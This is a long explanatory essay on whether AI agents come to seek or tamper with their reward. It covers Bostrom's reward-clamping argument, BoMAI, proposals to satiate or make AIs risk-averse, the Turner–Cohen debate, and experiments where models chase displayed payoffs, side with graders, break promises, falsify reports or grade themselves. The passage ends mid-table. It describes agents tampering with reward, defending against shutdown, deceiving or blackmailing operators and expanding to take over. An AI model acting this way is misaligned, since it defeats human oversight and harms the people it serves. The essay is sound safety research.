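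An agent whose reward sits in a single memory cell might still have reason to expand far beyond it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about a small region, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe, so that it could build defences around the region and computers to work out how best to use it. A single probe that copies itself could start the colonisation of a large part of the observable universe, so even a tiny improvement in safety might justify the resources needed to build and launch one.

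Bostrom limits this conclusion to agents with the necessary technology and no serious rivals. An agent that couldn't expand easily might find that more resources weren't worth the effort, and one that arrived late might find that others had already taken them.

### When wireheading might disable the agent

Bostrom concedes in a note to the chapter that some ways of building a reinforcement learner might lead to "safe incapacitation" when the AI discovers wireheading. He adds that this could easily go wrong for unexpected reasons.

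He doesn't describe such a design, but a simple trial-and-error learner is a plausible candidate. It improves its policy by comparing the rewards that follow different actions, so once the reward is 1 whatever it does, it has nothing to learn from. It would never learn to guard its power cable, because unplugging it would shut it down before it could learn from the event. A planner that searches only a few steps ahead might also fail to protect itself, just as Aslanides's maze agent ignored the wireheading tile when it was seven steps away.

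These agents are harmless because they can't foresee the threat. An agent that found its reward channel by reasoning about how the computer works could probably also work out that people might disconnect it. Some agents may be clever enough to clamp the signal but not to defend it. To rely on this, a designer would have to know that a system would stay in that range.

### What would make it stop?

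Bostrom's conclusion depends on the agent having something to gain and nothing to lose from further precautions, but a precaution could itself be dangerous. Suppose that cutting the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 per cent required a project with a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent. By the table's last row, the agent would refuse. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom notes that a dominant AI unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it. But the agent would still look for safe precautions.

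A designer might add a penalty, such as a small deduction from the reward for each unit of energy used. This fails if the penalty is part of the reward function, because an agent that clamps the signal bypasses the whole function, including the penalty. The penalty would have to be part of the agent's objective, separate from the signal.

Steep discounting makes precautions much less valuable. At a discount factor of 0.5, the whole future is worth at most 2, and an agent facing a 1 per cent risk per step already expects 1.98. To become ten times safer, it would accept a chance of immediate loss only if that chance were below 1 per cent, compared with 45 per cent at a discount factor of 0.99. Long projects also lose nearly all their appeal, since a benefit that starts in 20 steps has about a millionth of its full weight.

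Even this agent has a reason to take precautions if they require no sacrifice. Bostrom also considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially, while the speed of light limits its resources to slower growth. Expansion may still be worthwhile for this agent far into the future. It discounts the resources needed to launch a probe in 100 million years by the same factor as the benefit, so the comparison between them hardly changes.

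A finite horizon is a firmer limit on how far the agent would go to protect its reward. Suppose it counts only the next 50 steps, all equally, and has a 1 per cent risk of losing its reward for good at each step. It then expects 39.5 units of reward out of a possible 50. It has a reason to protect itself during those steps, but no reason to build a defence that takes 60 steps to complete. It would not seek resources in distant galaxies, although it might still lock the door of the server room.

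If the signal has no fixed maximum, the agent has a much stronger motive to expand. As in Yampolskiy's example, it could always use more memory to store a larger number. Each extra binary digit roughly doubles the largest number it can store, so the gains grow instead of shrinking. A fixed ceiling on the reward removes this motive but not the motive to protect the signal. It also doesn't prevent the first act of tampering. In an experiment, agents with a provably capped return still tampered.

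The agent might also be able to change how it counts time. Suppose it discounts by the number of steps, while the danger of interruption depends on the number of seconds. Running ten times as fast would then cut the risk per step to about a tenth and raise the value from 50.25 to 90.99, without the agent having to fight anyone. The agent could get most of the available benefit by speeding up its clock, but it would need better hardware to run faster than its current hardware allows. If the discounting followed a clock outside the agent's control, running faster would not bring this benefit.

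An agent that judges changes by its present goal has no reason to raise its discount factor, since caring more about the distant future would gain it nothing and might lose it something. But if a fault or a self-modification did set the factor to 1, the value of a clamped signal would be $1/h$, so every tenfold cut in the risk $h$ would multiply that value by ten, without limit.

### Is "good enough" a safe goal?

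Another idea is to build an agent that stops seeking reward once it has enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent designed to accept 95 per cent of the highest possible return could stop taking precautions once the risk fell to about 0.05 per cent per step.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses two versions of this idea, with paperclips as the example. In the first, the goal itself is a range, such as making between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. The AI can never be certain that its total is within the range, so it still gains a little by recounting the paperclips or building more computers to check for mistakes. A clamped agent with a modest reward target could likewise keep checking that the clamp was working.

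In the second version, the AI stops looking for plans as soon as it finds one with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. This removes the reason to go on checking for ever. The AI might well settle on a modest plan, but the rule doesn't ensure that it will. The first plan it thinks of could be the one that maximises its chance of success, which includes building infrastructure across the galaxy.

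### An agent in a sealed room

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter tried to make the limit more dependable in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step has a reward of zero.

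BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}$$

where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of the current episode $i$, which has $m$ steps. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about. Taking over the world would therefore bring it nothing, even if it knew exactly how to do it. An ordinary reward maximiser in the same room would have a reason to persuade the operator to help it escape, because it would also care about what happened afterwards.

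BoMAI has to learn a model of its world, and it might learn the wrong one. One possible model predicts the reward that the operator types, while another predicts the number stored in the computer, which somebody could alter after the episode. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If BoMAI adopted the second model, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changed the stored number.

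Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ memory cells for this gets an initial weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra cells cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model in which the outside world is frozen during the episode should need fewer cells than one that also tracks outside events. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

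The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model with a dangerous link to the outside world needs more memory than the true model. The evidence for this is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that successful agents on a public set of reinforcement learning tasks used more memory in larger environments, which supports only the general idea. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm, and it covers only BoMAI's eventual behaviour. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

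Nobody could build BoMAI as described, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it, but in theory it is very capable. A human mentor takes over some episodes, less and less often, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The room limits BoMAI's ambitions, but BoMAI still seeks reward and can gain it by deceiving the operator, because a convincing answer earns as much as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, since people who discover a faulty answer can come back better informed and try again. They are more concerned about blackmail. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it got a high reward, and it would have no reason to call the damage off. They argue, however, that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

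That reply works only if the operator knows which actions would carry out the threat. More generally, BoMAI gains nothing from either harming the outside world or avoiding harm to it. If it designed a drug that impressed the operator, it would get the same reward whether or not the drug had terrible side effects a year later.

### Keeping a reward seeker content

Real AI systems have to work outside sealed rooms, so developers might try to satiate them instead of confining them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* develops this idea and compares reward-seeking to hunger. Hunger doesn't make someone a bad person, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. A hungry dog will work for a trainer who has food and is watching, but it is less helpful when it is out of sight or near a spilled bag of food. Much AI safety research is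 hard for people to check, so it resembles work done out of the trainer's sight.

The proposal includes a way to decide how much to give the AI. Developers offer it a choice between a guaranteed benefit and a lottery. The lottery might have a 99 per cent chance of giving the AI whatever it wants most among the things they can easily provide, and otherwise gives a neutral outcome, such as the average reward. Developers adjust the guaranteed benefit until the AI has no preference between the two, then provide that benefit after every task unless they catch the AI undermining their control. If the AI wants actual training updates, they can apply a full-reward update to a copy that they never deploy.

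An AI whose desires all take few resources to satisfy should then rebel only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times the probability it gives to the developers keeping their promise. If it is 95 per cent sure they will keep it, the threshold is about 94 per cent. If it thinks they are as likely to break the promise as to keep it, the threshold falls below 50 per cent, however much they promise. The AI has reason to doubt them, since developers control much of what it sees and could plant false memories of promises kept.

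Redwood Research lists several other problems. An AI might hide desires that are hard to satisfy. If easily satisfied desires made up 90 per cent of its motivation and an ambition for power the other 10 per cent, satisfying the easy ones would leave the ambition driving its behaviour, although the AI would still be afraid of losing its rewards. A satisfied AI might also become lazy, because the hope of reward may be what keeps it working after its code has failed a test for the tenth time. Training could restore the effort, but it might do this by making the AI want more, so that the old reward no longer satisfied it.

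It may be hard even to find out what the AI wants. In two short trials, Claude Opus 4.6 was told about the proposal and offered a choice. It generally denied having such preferences, though in one trial it reluctantly picked a $50 donation to charity. These trials can't settle whether the model was answering honestly or had concluded that admitting to unintended desires would look bad.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose an AI's utility from $x$ dollars is $1 - e^{-x/10}$, which never exceeds 1. A payment of $40 for not rebelling is worth 0.98, so the AI would not rebel, however much money it could gain, unless it had at least a 98 per cent chance of winning.

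The scheme fails for an AI that is nearly certain to win, as its proponents accept. Critics add that a cautious AI may wait until it is strong enough, whereas a reckless one might try too early, fail, and give people a useful warning. One reply in the discussion on Forethought's newsletter is that such failed attempts also do damage.

Risk aversion also does little to restrain Bostrom's clamped agent, which already controls its reward signal. A cautious agent is likely to want backup systems and defences as insurance. Payments and risk aversion may keep an AI from seizing control, but if it seizes control anyway, they give it no clear reason to leave the rest of the world alone. Redwood Research presents satiation mainly as a way to get honest help from AIs that cannot yet take over.

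### Would the agent clamp its reward at all?

The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) doubts that many agents would clamp their reward. He argues that simple learners mostly won't know how to wirehead, though they may do it by accident, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb for ever. He thinks more sophisticated agents would understand how, but would see that wireheading defeats their present goals.

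He illustrates this reasoning with a parent whose utility is their own happiness plus half the happiness of each of two children. Suppose the parent's happiness is 5 and each child's is 8, for a total utility of 13. A machine could raise the parent's happiness to 10 and make the parent believe each child's was also 10, while neglect reduced each child's real happiness to 2. Before connecting, the parent works out that life in the machine would be worth $10 + 1 + 1 = 12$, and refuses. Once connected, the parent would believe the total was 20.

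Tomasik suggests, "crudely", that what matters is whether the agent evaluates an action before or after taking it. An agent that evaluates beforehand, with its original goals and beliefs, won't approve a change that merely makes it think it has succeeded. He would therefore separate the part of an AI that forms beliefs from the part that chooses actions, and prevent the AI from choosing actions that corrupt its beliefs.

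But a reward maximiser can judge the clamp in advance and still approve of it, as Tomasik's own example of a wireheading agent does, so timing can't be the whole explanation. The argument therefore applies to agents with goals about the world, such as the parent, but Bostrom's agent has no such goals.

*Superintelligence and wireheading* argues that even an agent with a goal about the world could wirehead if parts of its algorithm became much more capable than the whole. For instance, a component that gets an internal score for its predictions might learn to manipulate that score. Tomasik is unsure of his conclusion, and mentions having heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves.

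If Tomasik is right, wireheading will be rarer, but AI will not necessarily be safer. An agent that refuses to fake success has to change the world to achieve it, and won't settle for an easy way to satisfy itself as Bach's lazy superintelligence would. Tomasik expects most AIs with sophisticated beliefs about the world to want to spread into space, if only to gain computing power and protect themselves.

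## Do trained agents come to want reward?

The calculations so far all assume an agent that aims at reward. Bostrom stipulated such an agent, but developers of real systems rarely write a goal into them. They run a training algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (its weights) so that the network earns more reward. The trained network may want reward itself, or it may want something that brought reward during training, such as an office without cans. In the second case, it would have no obvious reason to clamp its signal.

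### What a training update does

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. *REINFORCE*, an early version, dates from 1992. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives its objective for a language model, which is to find the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; R(x, y)$$

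Here $x$ is a question from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is an answer that the model's policy $\pi_\theta$ produces, and $R$ is the reward for that answer. Nobody can calculate this average over all possible answers, so the algorithm works from samples:

1. The model receives a question and produces an answer, picking each word at random according to its current probabilities.
2. A separate program, the grader, gives the answer a reward.
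3. The algorithm works out how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of that answer.
4. It shifts the weights in the direction that makes the answer more likely, in proportion to the reward.

In symbols, with $\alpha$ for the size of the step, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Developers usually subtract the average reward first, so that answers with below-average scores become less likely.

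The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. The network need not receive it as an input, and the update contains no instruction to pursue it. The update strengthens whatever calculations produced the answer. If the can robot found a can by recognising its shape and driving towards it, the update strengthens the calculations behind both steps. It would also strengthen a calculation about how to get reward, but only if the robot was already making one.

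The update also depends on what the agent actually tries. Take a simple policy that keeps one adjustable score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. On average, training pushes the score of action $a$ by an amount proportional to

$$\pi(a)\,\big(R_a - \bar R\big)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the action, $R_a$ its reward and $\bar R$ the policy's average reward. Suppose that tampering pays 1, honest work pays 0.6, and the robot tampers by chance once in a million steps. The difference in reward is large, but the first factor shrinks the average push to 0.0000004. In 100,000 steps of training, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the robot never tampers at all, and in that case training never rewards it for tampering.

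### Turner's case

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, built an influential argument on this mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that agents trained this way will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. He thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests something pleasant, so he proposes "cognition-updater" instead.

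In Turner's main example, people train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's calculations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so pressing the button strengthens those calculations. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason why it would, since training has never reinforced a decision aimed at the button, and by now the robot cares about rubbish. It can also foresee that pressing the button would reinforce the pressing, until it no longer bothered with rubbish. That result is bad by its present values, so it leaves the button alone. Tomasik's parent refused the happiness machine for much the same reason, and Turner thinks this is why people don't usually wirehead.

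The argument fails if the robot hits the button by accident before it can foresee the consequences, because the update would then make it more likely to hit the button again. To prevent this, Turner suggests keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee those consequences.

Some reinforcement learning theorems guarantee that certain algorithms reach the policy with the most reward, provided the agent explores thoroughly. These theorems seem to contradict Turner, but he doesn't expect them to apply to wireheading, because a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

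He also rejects the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it did not produce animals whose aim is to pass on genes. Training that selects for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as it favours one that seeks reward.

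### Replies to Turner

Turner limited his argument to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without building an explicit model of the environment. One critic replied that the argument can fail even for these methods, because a model-free algorithm may train a network that learns to plan internally, and the goal of that planning may be reward. The update formula describes the training algorithm and doesn't determine what kind of algorithm the trained network runs.

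Varied training may also favour reward as a goal, a possibility Turner himself raised. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, training reinforces its maze-solving calculations only in mazes. But the calculation "work out what earns reward here, and do that" could be useful in every task. Turner answered that other motives would also produce good results in every task, so reward-seeking has no special advantage. He is right that other motives could score as well, but this doesn't settle which motive a network would learn most easily.

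In 2022 Turner argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent pursued it early in training, before other values had formed, and that an agent at that stage would not yet know what reward was. A reply about language models changed his mind. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, including text about reinforcement learning, before it receives its first reward. It can therefore have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen them.

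Turner accepted this in 2025 and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that models may have learned the stereotype of the clever AI that always chases reward, and may act it out. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser. He also maintains that reward-seeking has to be demonstrated, because it doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, and some of his critics agree.

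Many readers thought that the spread of reward hacking had refuted Turner. He replies that a model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended solution but need not care about the reward signal. He points to an Anthropic experiment in which a model rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

He has also said he would be proved wrong if standard training produced a system that both chose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself. This test is demanding, because a system that cared only about its score would still fail the second condition if it had found no way to raise that score except by pleasing the grader.

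### The number on the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different kind of agent, one that learns about its goal from what it observes. They argue that such an agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

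In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the thought experiment behind the paper. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. This removes the problem of measuring goodness, so any remaining problem must have another cause. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the number.

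Until somebody interferes, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen, as with AIXI and the voltage on its wire. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a card with a 1 on it up to the camera. Under the first hypothesis it should receive 0.6, and under the second it should receive 1. It receives 1, because the system takes the reward from the camera. The experiment therefore supports the second hypothesis, which is the one the designers would least like the agent to hold.

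The potential gain makes the experiment attractive even to an agent that doubts it will work. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the camera hypothesis. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving the box at 0.6 is worth 60. If the camera hypothesis is right, the card is worth 100, a gain of 40. If it is wrong, the agent has wasted one step, which costs at most 0.6. The agent should try the card when

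$$40p > 0.6\,(1-p)$$

which is true for any $p$ above about 1.5 per cent. At a discount factor of 0.999 the threshold falls to about 0.15 per cent. Turner's robot tampers only if it happens to try tampering, whereas this agent has a reason to try.

The conclusion of Cohen and colleagues rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would.
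2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents, if winning is possible at all.

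The last two assumptions extend the argument from an agent putting a card in front of a camera to a conflict with the people who would remove the card. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen writes that a sufficiently advanced long-term planner that met all six assumptions would cause everyone to die. He gives each assumption a probability rather than treating it as certain, and argues that the total risk is above 35 per cent.

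The third assumption seems less secure for language models than for an agent that starts with no knowledge. A model trained on descriptions of millions of human projects has learned that people who post a score normally care about what it measures. That might push $p$ below the threshold, although even very little doubt can make the experiment worthwhile for a patient agent. The fourth assumption also depends on the agent's surroundings. If people are watching the camera, the agent could lose far more than one step of work by holding up a card.

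A deeper objection is that the argument assumes the agent is trying to get reward. Cohen says on Hear This Idea that a reinforcement learning agent learns how its actions lead to reward and then selects actions to maximise it. Such an agent is a reward maximiser from the beginning, and the ambiguity matters because the agent has to work out where its reward comes from. Turner's robot has learned to deal with rubbish and never considers this question. Even if the camera hypothesis were certain to be true, it would give the robot no reason to hold up a card.

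The interviewer asks why the designers couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replies that there is no clear way to turn a sentence into a program that selects actions accordingly. This reply is less convincing than it was, because language models now routinely act on written instructions. But developers use rewards to train them to do this, so we still have to ask what the models learned from those rewards.

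### Planners and policies

Turner and Cohen disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they describe different kinds of agent. A planner uses a model of its environment to predict the result of each action, then picks the action with the best predicted result. A policy without search goes directly from a situation to an action, using habits that training has reinforced.

If a planner's model correctly predicts that writing to a memory cell will produce a reward of 1 at every step, the planner can choose that action the first time it considers it, even if it has never tampered with its reward before. A policy with no history of tampering would first have to take the action by chance. However, a planner can only consider what its model covers. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to predict rewards in Go and chess and searched through possible moves, but its model covered only the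 game, so it could not consider tampering.

Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, because it is defined to maximise reward, but he doubts that AIXI resembles any system people will train. He doesn't expect reward optimisation even from a program that searches through moves and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions it reaches. He thinks whether a system optimises reward probably depends on how much of its computation goes into search when it acts.

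According to *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the agents that David Silver and Richard Sutton propose for the next stage of AI are more like MuZero than like language models. These agents would learn from their own experience in the world, so their models of it could come to include the process that produces their reward.

Language models that reason in writing before they answer are hard to classify. Even if they were trained with a policy-gradient method, they can compare plans in their reasoning, including plans they have never tried. If a model reasons about what a grader will check, it can pursue reward in new situations without a separate planning program. Whether models do this is an empirical question.

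### A model that learned to follow the money

Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, tested whether training can create a general habit of pursuing a visible payoff. They trained language models in a simulated workplace called MoneyWorld, with a dashboard that displayed the payoff. The models came to pursue the displayed payoff even in areas of work they had not trained on, and did the real task worse as a result. Models that had never seen the dashboard stayed honest.

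The description of the design and the figures that follow come from an AI-generated podcast episode about the paper, *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026). In each scenario, the model reads about a job and picks from a menu of actions. Each action has a hidden payoff in money, which training rewards, and a hidden score for work quality, which Che and Wu use only for measurement. The actions with the highest payoffs do the job badly.

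In the first version, the wording of an action showed whether it paid well. Che and Wu trained one group of models with a correct dashboard, one with a random dashboard and one with no dashboard. All three groups learned to favour actions that paid well, and the average quality of their work fell from about 8.5 to 3. The dashboard made no measurable difference in models with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters. This was ordinary reward hacking, and the models gained nothing from reading the dashboard because the wording already gave them the same information.

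In the second version, a particular style of action, such as speed or pleasing the user, earned the most reward in each episode, and only the dashboard showed which style it was. An action in that style earned about 14, an honest action earned about 4, and a blind guess among the others earned less than 3 on average. Reading the dashboard therefore added about 10 per episode. The table shows what the models did in new areas of work.

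| Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dashboard | Dashboard visible | Chased the displayed payoff in 97 to 100% of cases |
| Correct dashboard | Displayed target rewritten | Switched to the new target |
| Correct dashboard | Dashboard hidden | Chased payoffs in about 10% of cases, otherwise honest |
| No dashboard, or a random one | Same tests | Stayed honest |

The habit also overrode the models' earlier safety training. Che and Wu trained the models only on harmless money tasks, such as sales and tutoring, and then gave them decisions with a safety risk, in areas such as hiring and healthcare triage. The models chose the unsafe action every time the dashboard showed that it paid, and always chose the safe action when the dashboard was hidden. In one case, a model that had previously sent a patient's file for review marked it as low priority to clear the queue.

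The most striking percentages come from an unrealistic form of training. Che and Wu scored the model on every action in the menu at once, so it didn't have to discover the ones with high payoffs. When it learned only from the actions it took, it pursued payoffs in 77 to 83 per cent of new cases outside the safety tests. One model showed no effect until they made its choices more random during training. Every decision was a single multiple-choice question, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for hours on open-ended tasks.

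Another test bears directly on Turner's point about exploration. Che and Wu let models learn in a setting where one unsafe action earned about three times as much reward as the safe one. When the dashboard showed the larger reward, models with the money training adopted the unsafe action in all three runs. When the reward was hidden, they did so in none, because they never tried the action and so never received the reward for it. Models without the money training adopted the unsafe action in one or two of three runs when the reward was shown. The samples are very small, but they suggest how a learned habit of looking for reward can lead a model to actions it would rarely have found by chance.

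The results fit Turner's account of how training works, but they weaken the reassurance people often draw from it. Training strengthened the calculations that led to reward, and in the second version of MoneyWorld these had to include reading the dashboard. The models may have wanted reward and treated the dashboard as information about it, or they may have learned to do whatever the dashboard favoured. Rewriting the dashboard can't show which explanation is right. The models never altered the dashboard themselves, so this was not wireheading.

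### Reasoning about the grader

Commercial models have no dashboard of this kind, but they can guess how somebody will score their work. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this in versions of o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, saved during capability training and before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task as presented.

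Metagaming became more common as training went on, both in tests of alignment and in difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also increasingly searched its surroundings for a grader. One transcript includes the line "we only care about grade for this conversation". Safety training reduced metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, but only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent in an impossible coding task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large fall reflects better motives or reasoning that the model no longer writes down.

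A follow-up post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a simple test. The model was told to give one kind of number, odd or even, but a hint in the prompt indicated that the other kind would earn the reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the finished product. It did not when the researchers relabelled the reward as a "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever the hint mentioned. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that this would be misaligned and that a person would review its reasoning. In some of those cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

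A model's written reasoning is still uncertain evidence of its motives. Turner notes that a model may write "to get higher reward" as a loose way of saying "to do well", or because its training data included descriptions of AIs talking this way. A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models' motives through their behaviour. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the developers acts the same as one that tries to satisfy the grader. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and measured whether its behaviour changed to match.

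To do this, they trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one version of this invented world, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In the other version, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party preferred and never how an AI behaved, so the model could not simply imitate them. If $R_1$ is the rate of single quotation marks in the first world and $R_2$ the rate in the second, the measure of reward-seeking is

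$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sided with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure from levelling off when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

The design requires the parties to have opposing preferences. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about only one party at a time, and the models concluded that the others probably agreed, so a model that learned that the grader liked a certain style might have used that style to please the user.

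They applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of its capability training, using three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. During training, the model showed a growing tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or (as a control) European Union law. This increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed in the other two. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

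They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

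In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. On the logarithmic scale, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the trained version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model had probably learned something broader than that. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose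 only from 2 to 15 points.

To check their method, the researchers trained three models, one to favour the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether it could tell them apart. It usually could, but the model trained to favour users sided slightly with the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training on documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

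Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found traces of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, but most of the changes were superficial, such as less use of the stylistic habits that graders tend to favour.

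One critic distinguishes pursuing reward from acting on reflexes instilled by past reward. In everyday use, a model may keep claiming success too early even when the user plainly dislikes it and no grader is likely to be present. A model flexibly pursuing approval should adapt, so the habit looks more like the behaviour of Turner's robot. The same critic accepts that models adapt to their graders in some settings. The two kinds of behaviour can coexist in one system, and Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as varying with the situation.

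### Reward as an end or as a means

None of these experiments shows that a model wants reward for its own sake. A model might try to score well because it wants the score, or because a good score keeps further training from changing some other goal it has. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because in both cases the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

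Readers of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about whether o3 was more likely to want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. One thought that only a model interested in its immediate reward would take such obvious bait, because a model with a hidden long-term plan would avoid revealing itself. The reply was that this version of o3 had not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to think that chasing a score would count against it. It might also have reasoned, correctly, that nobody would retrain it extensively over a score. According to the reply, it may be hard to establish which kind of motive such a model has.

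Bostrom's argument is about agents that want reward for its own sake. Such an agent would have a reason to hold its reward signal at the maximum if it gained control of it. An agent that wants reward only to protect its other goals from retraining would lose interest in reward once people could no longer retrain it, and would pursue those goals instead.

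## What have experiments shown?

The models in MoneyWorld could read a payoff but not change it, and o3 could only guess what its grader would reward. Other researchers have given agents some control over the reward itself. In the simplest of these experiments, the agent states what its reward should be.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting followed up their proof about tampering with an experiment on two small open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The proof turns on how an action affects what the agent observes. They call an action task-focused if it does so only by changing the state of the world. Once such an action $a$ has led to state $s'$, the probability of observing $o$ depends on the state alone:

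$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s')$$

A tampering action changes the observation directly. Tampering is the better choice if it is always available and always brings the maximum reward, while task-focused actions average less. This applies to a model whose reward is the grade it gives itself, unless it never makes a mistake.

The models had three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. ROUGE, an automatic measure, scored each summary by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. Africa and Ting trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three arrangements.

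| Arrangement | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Self-grade | Yes | The model's own grade |

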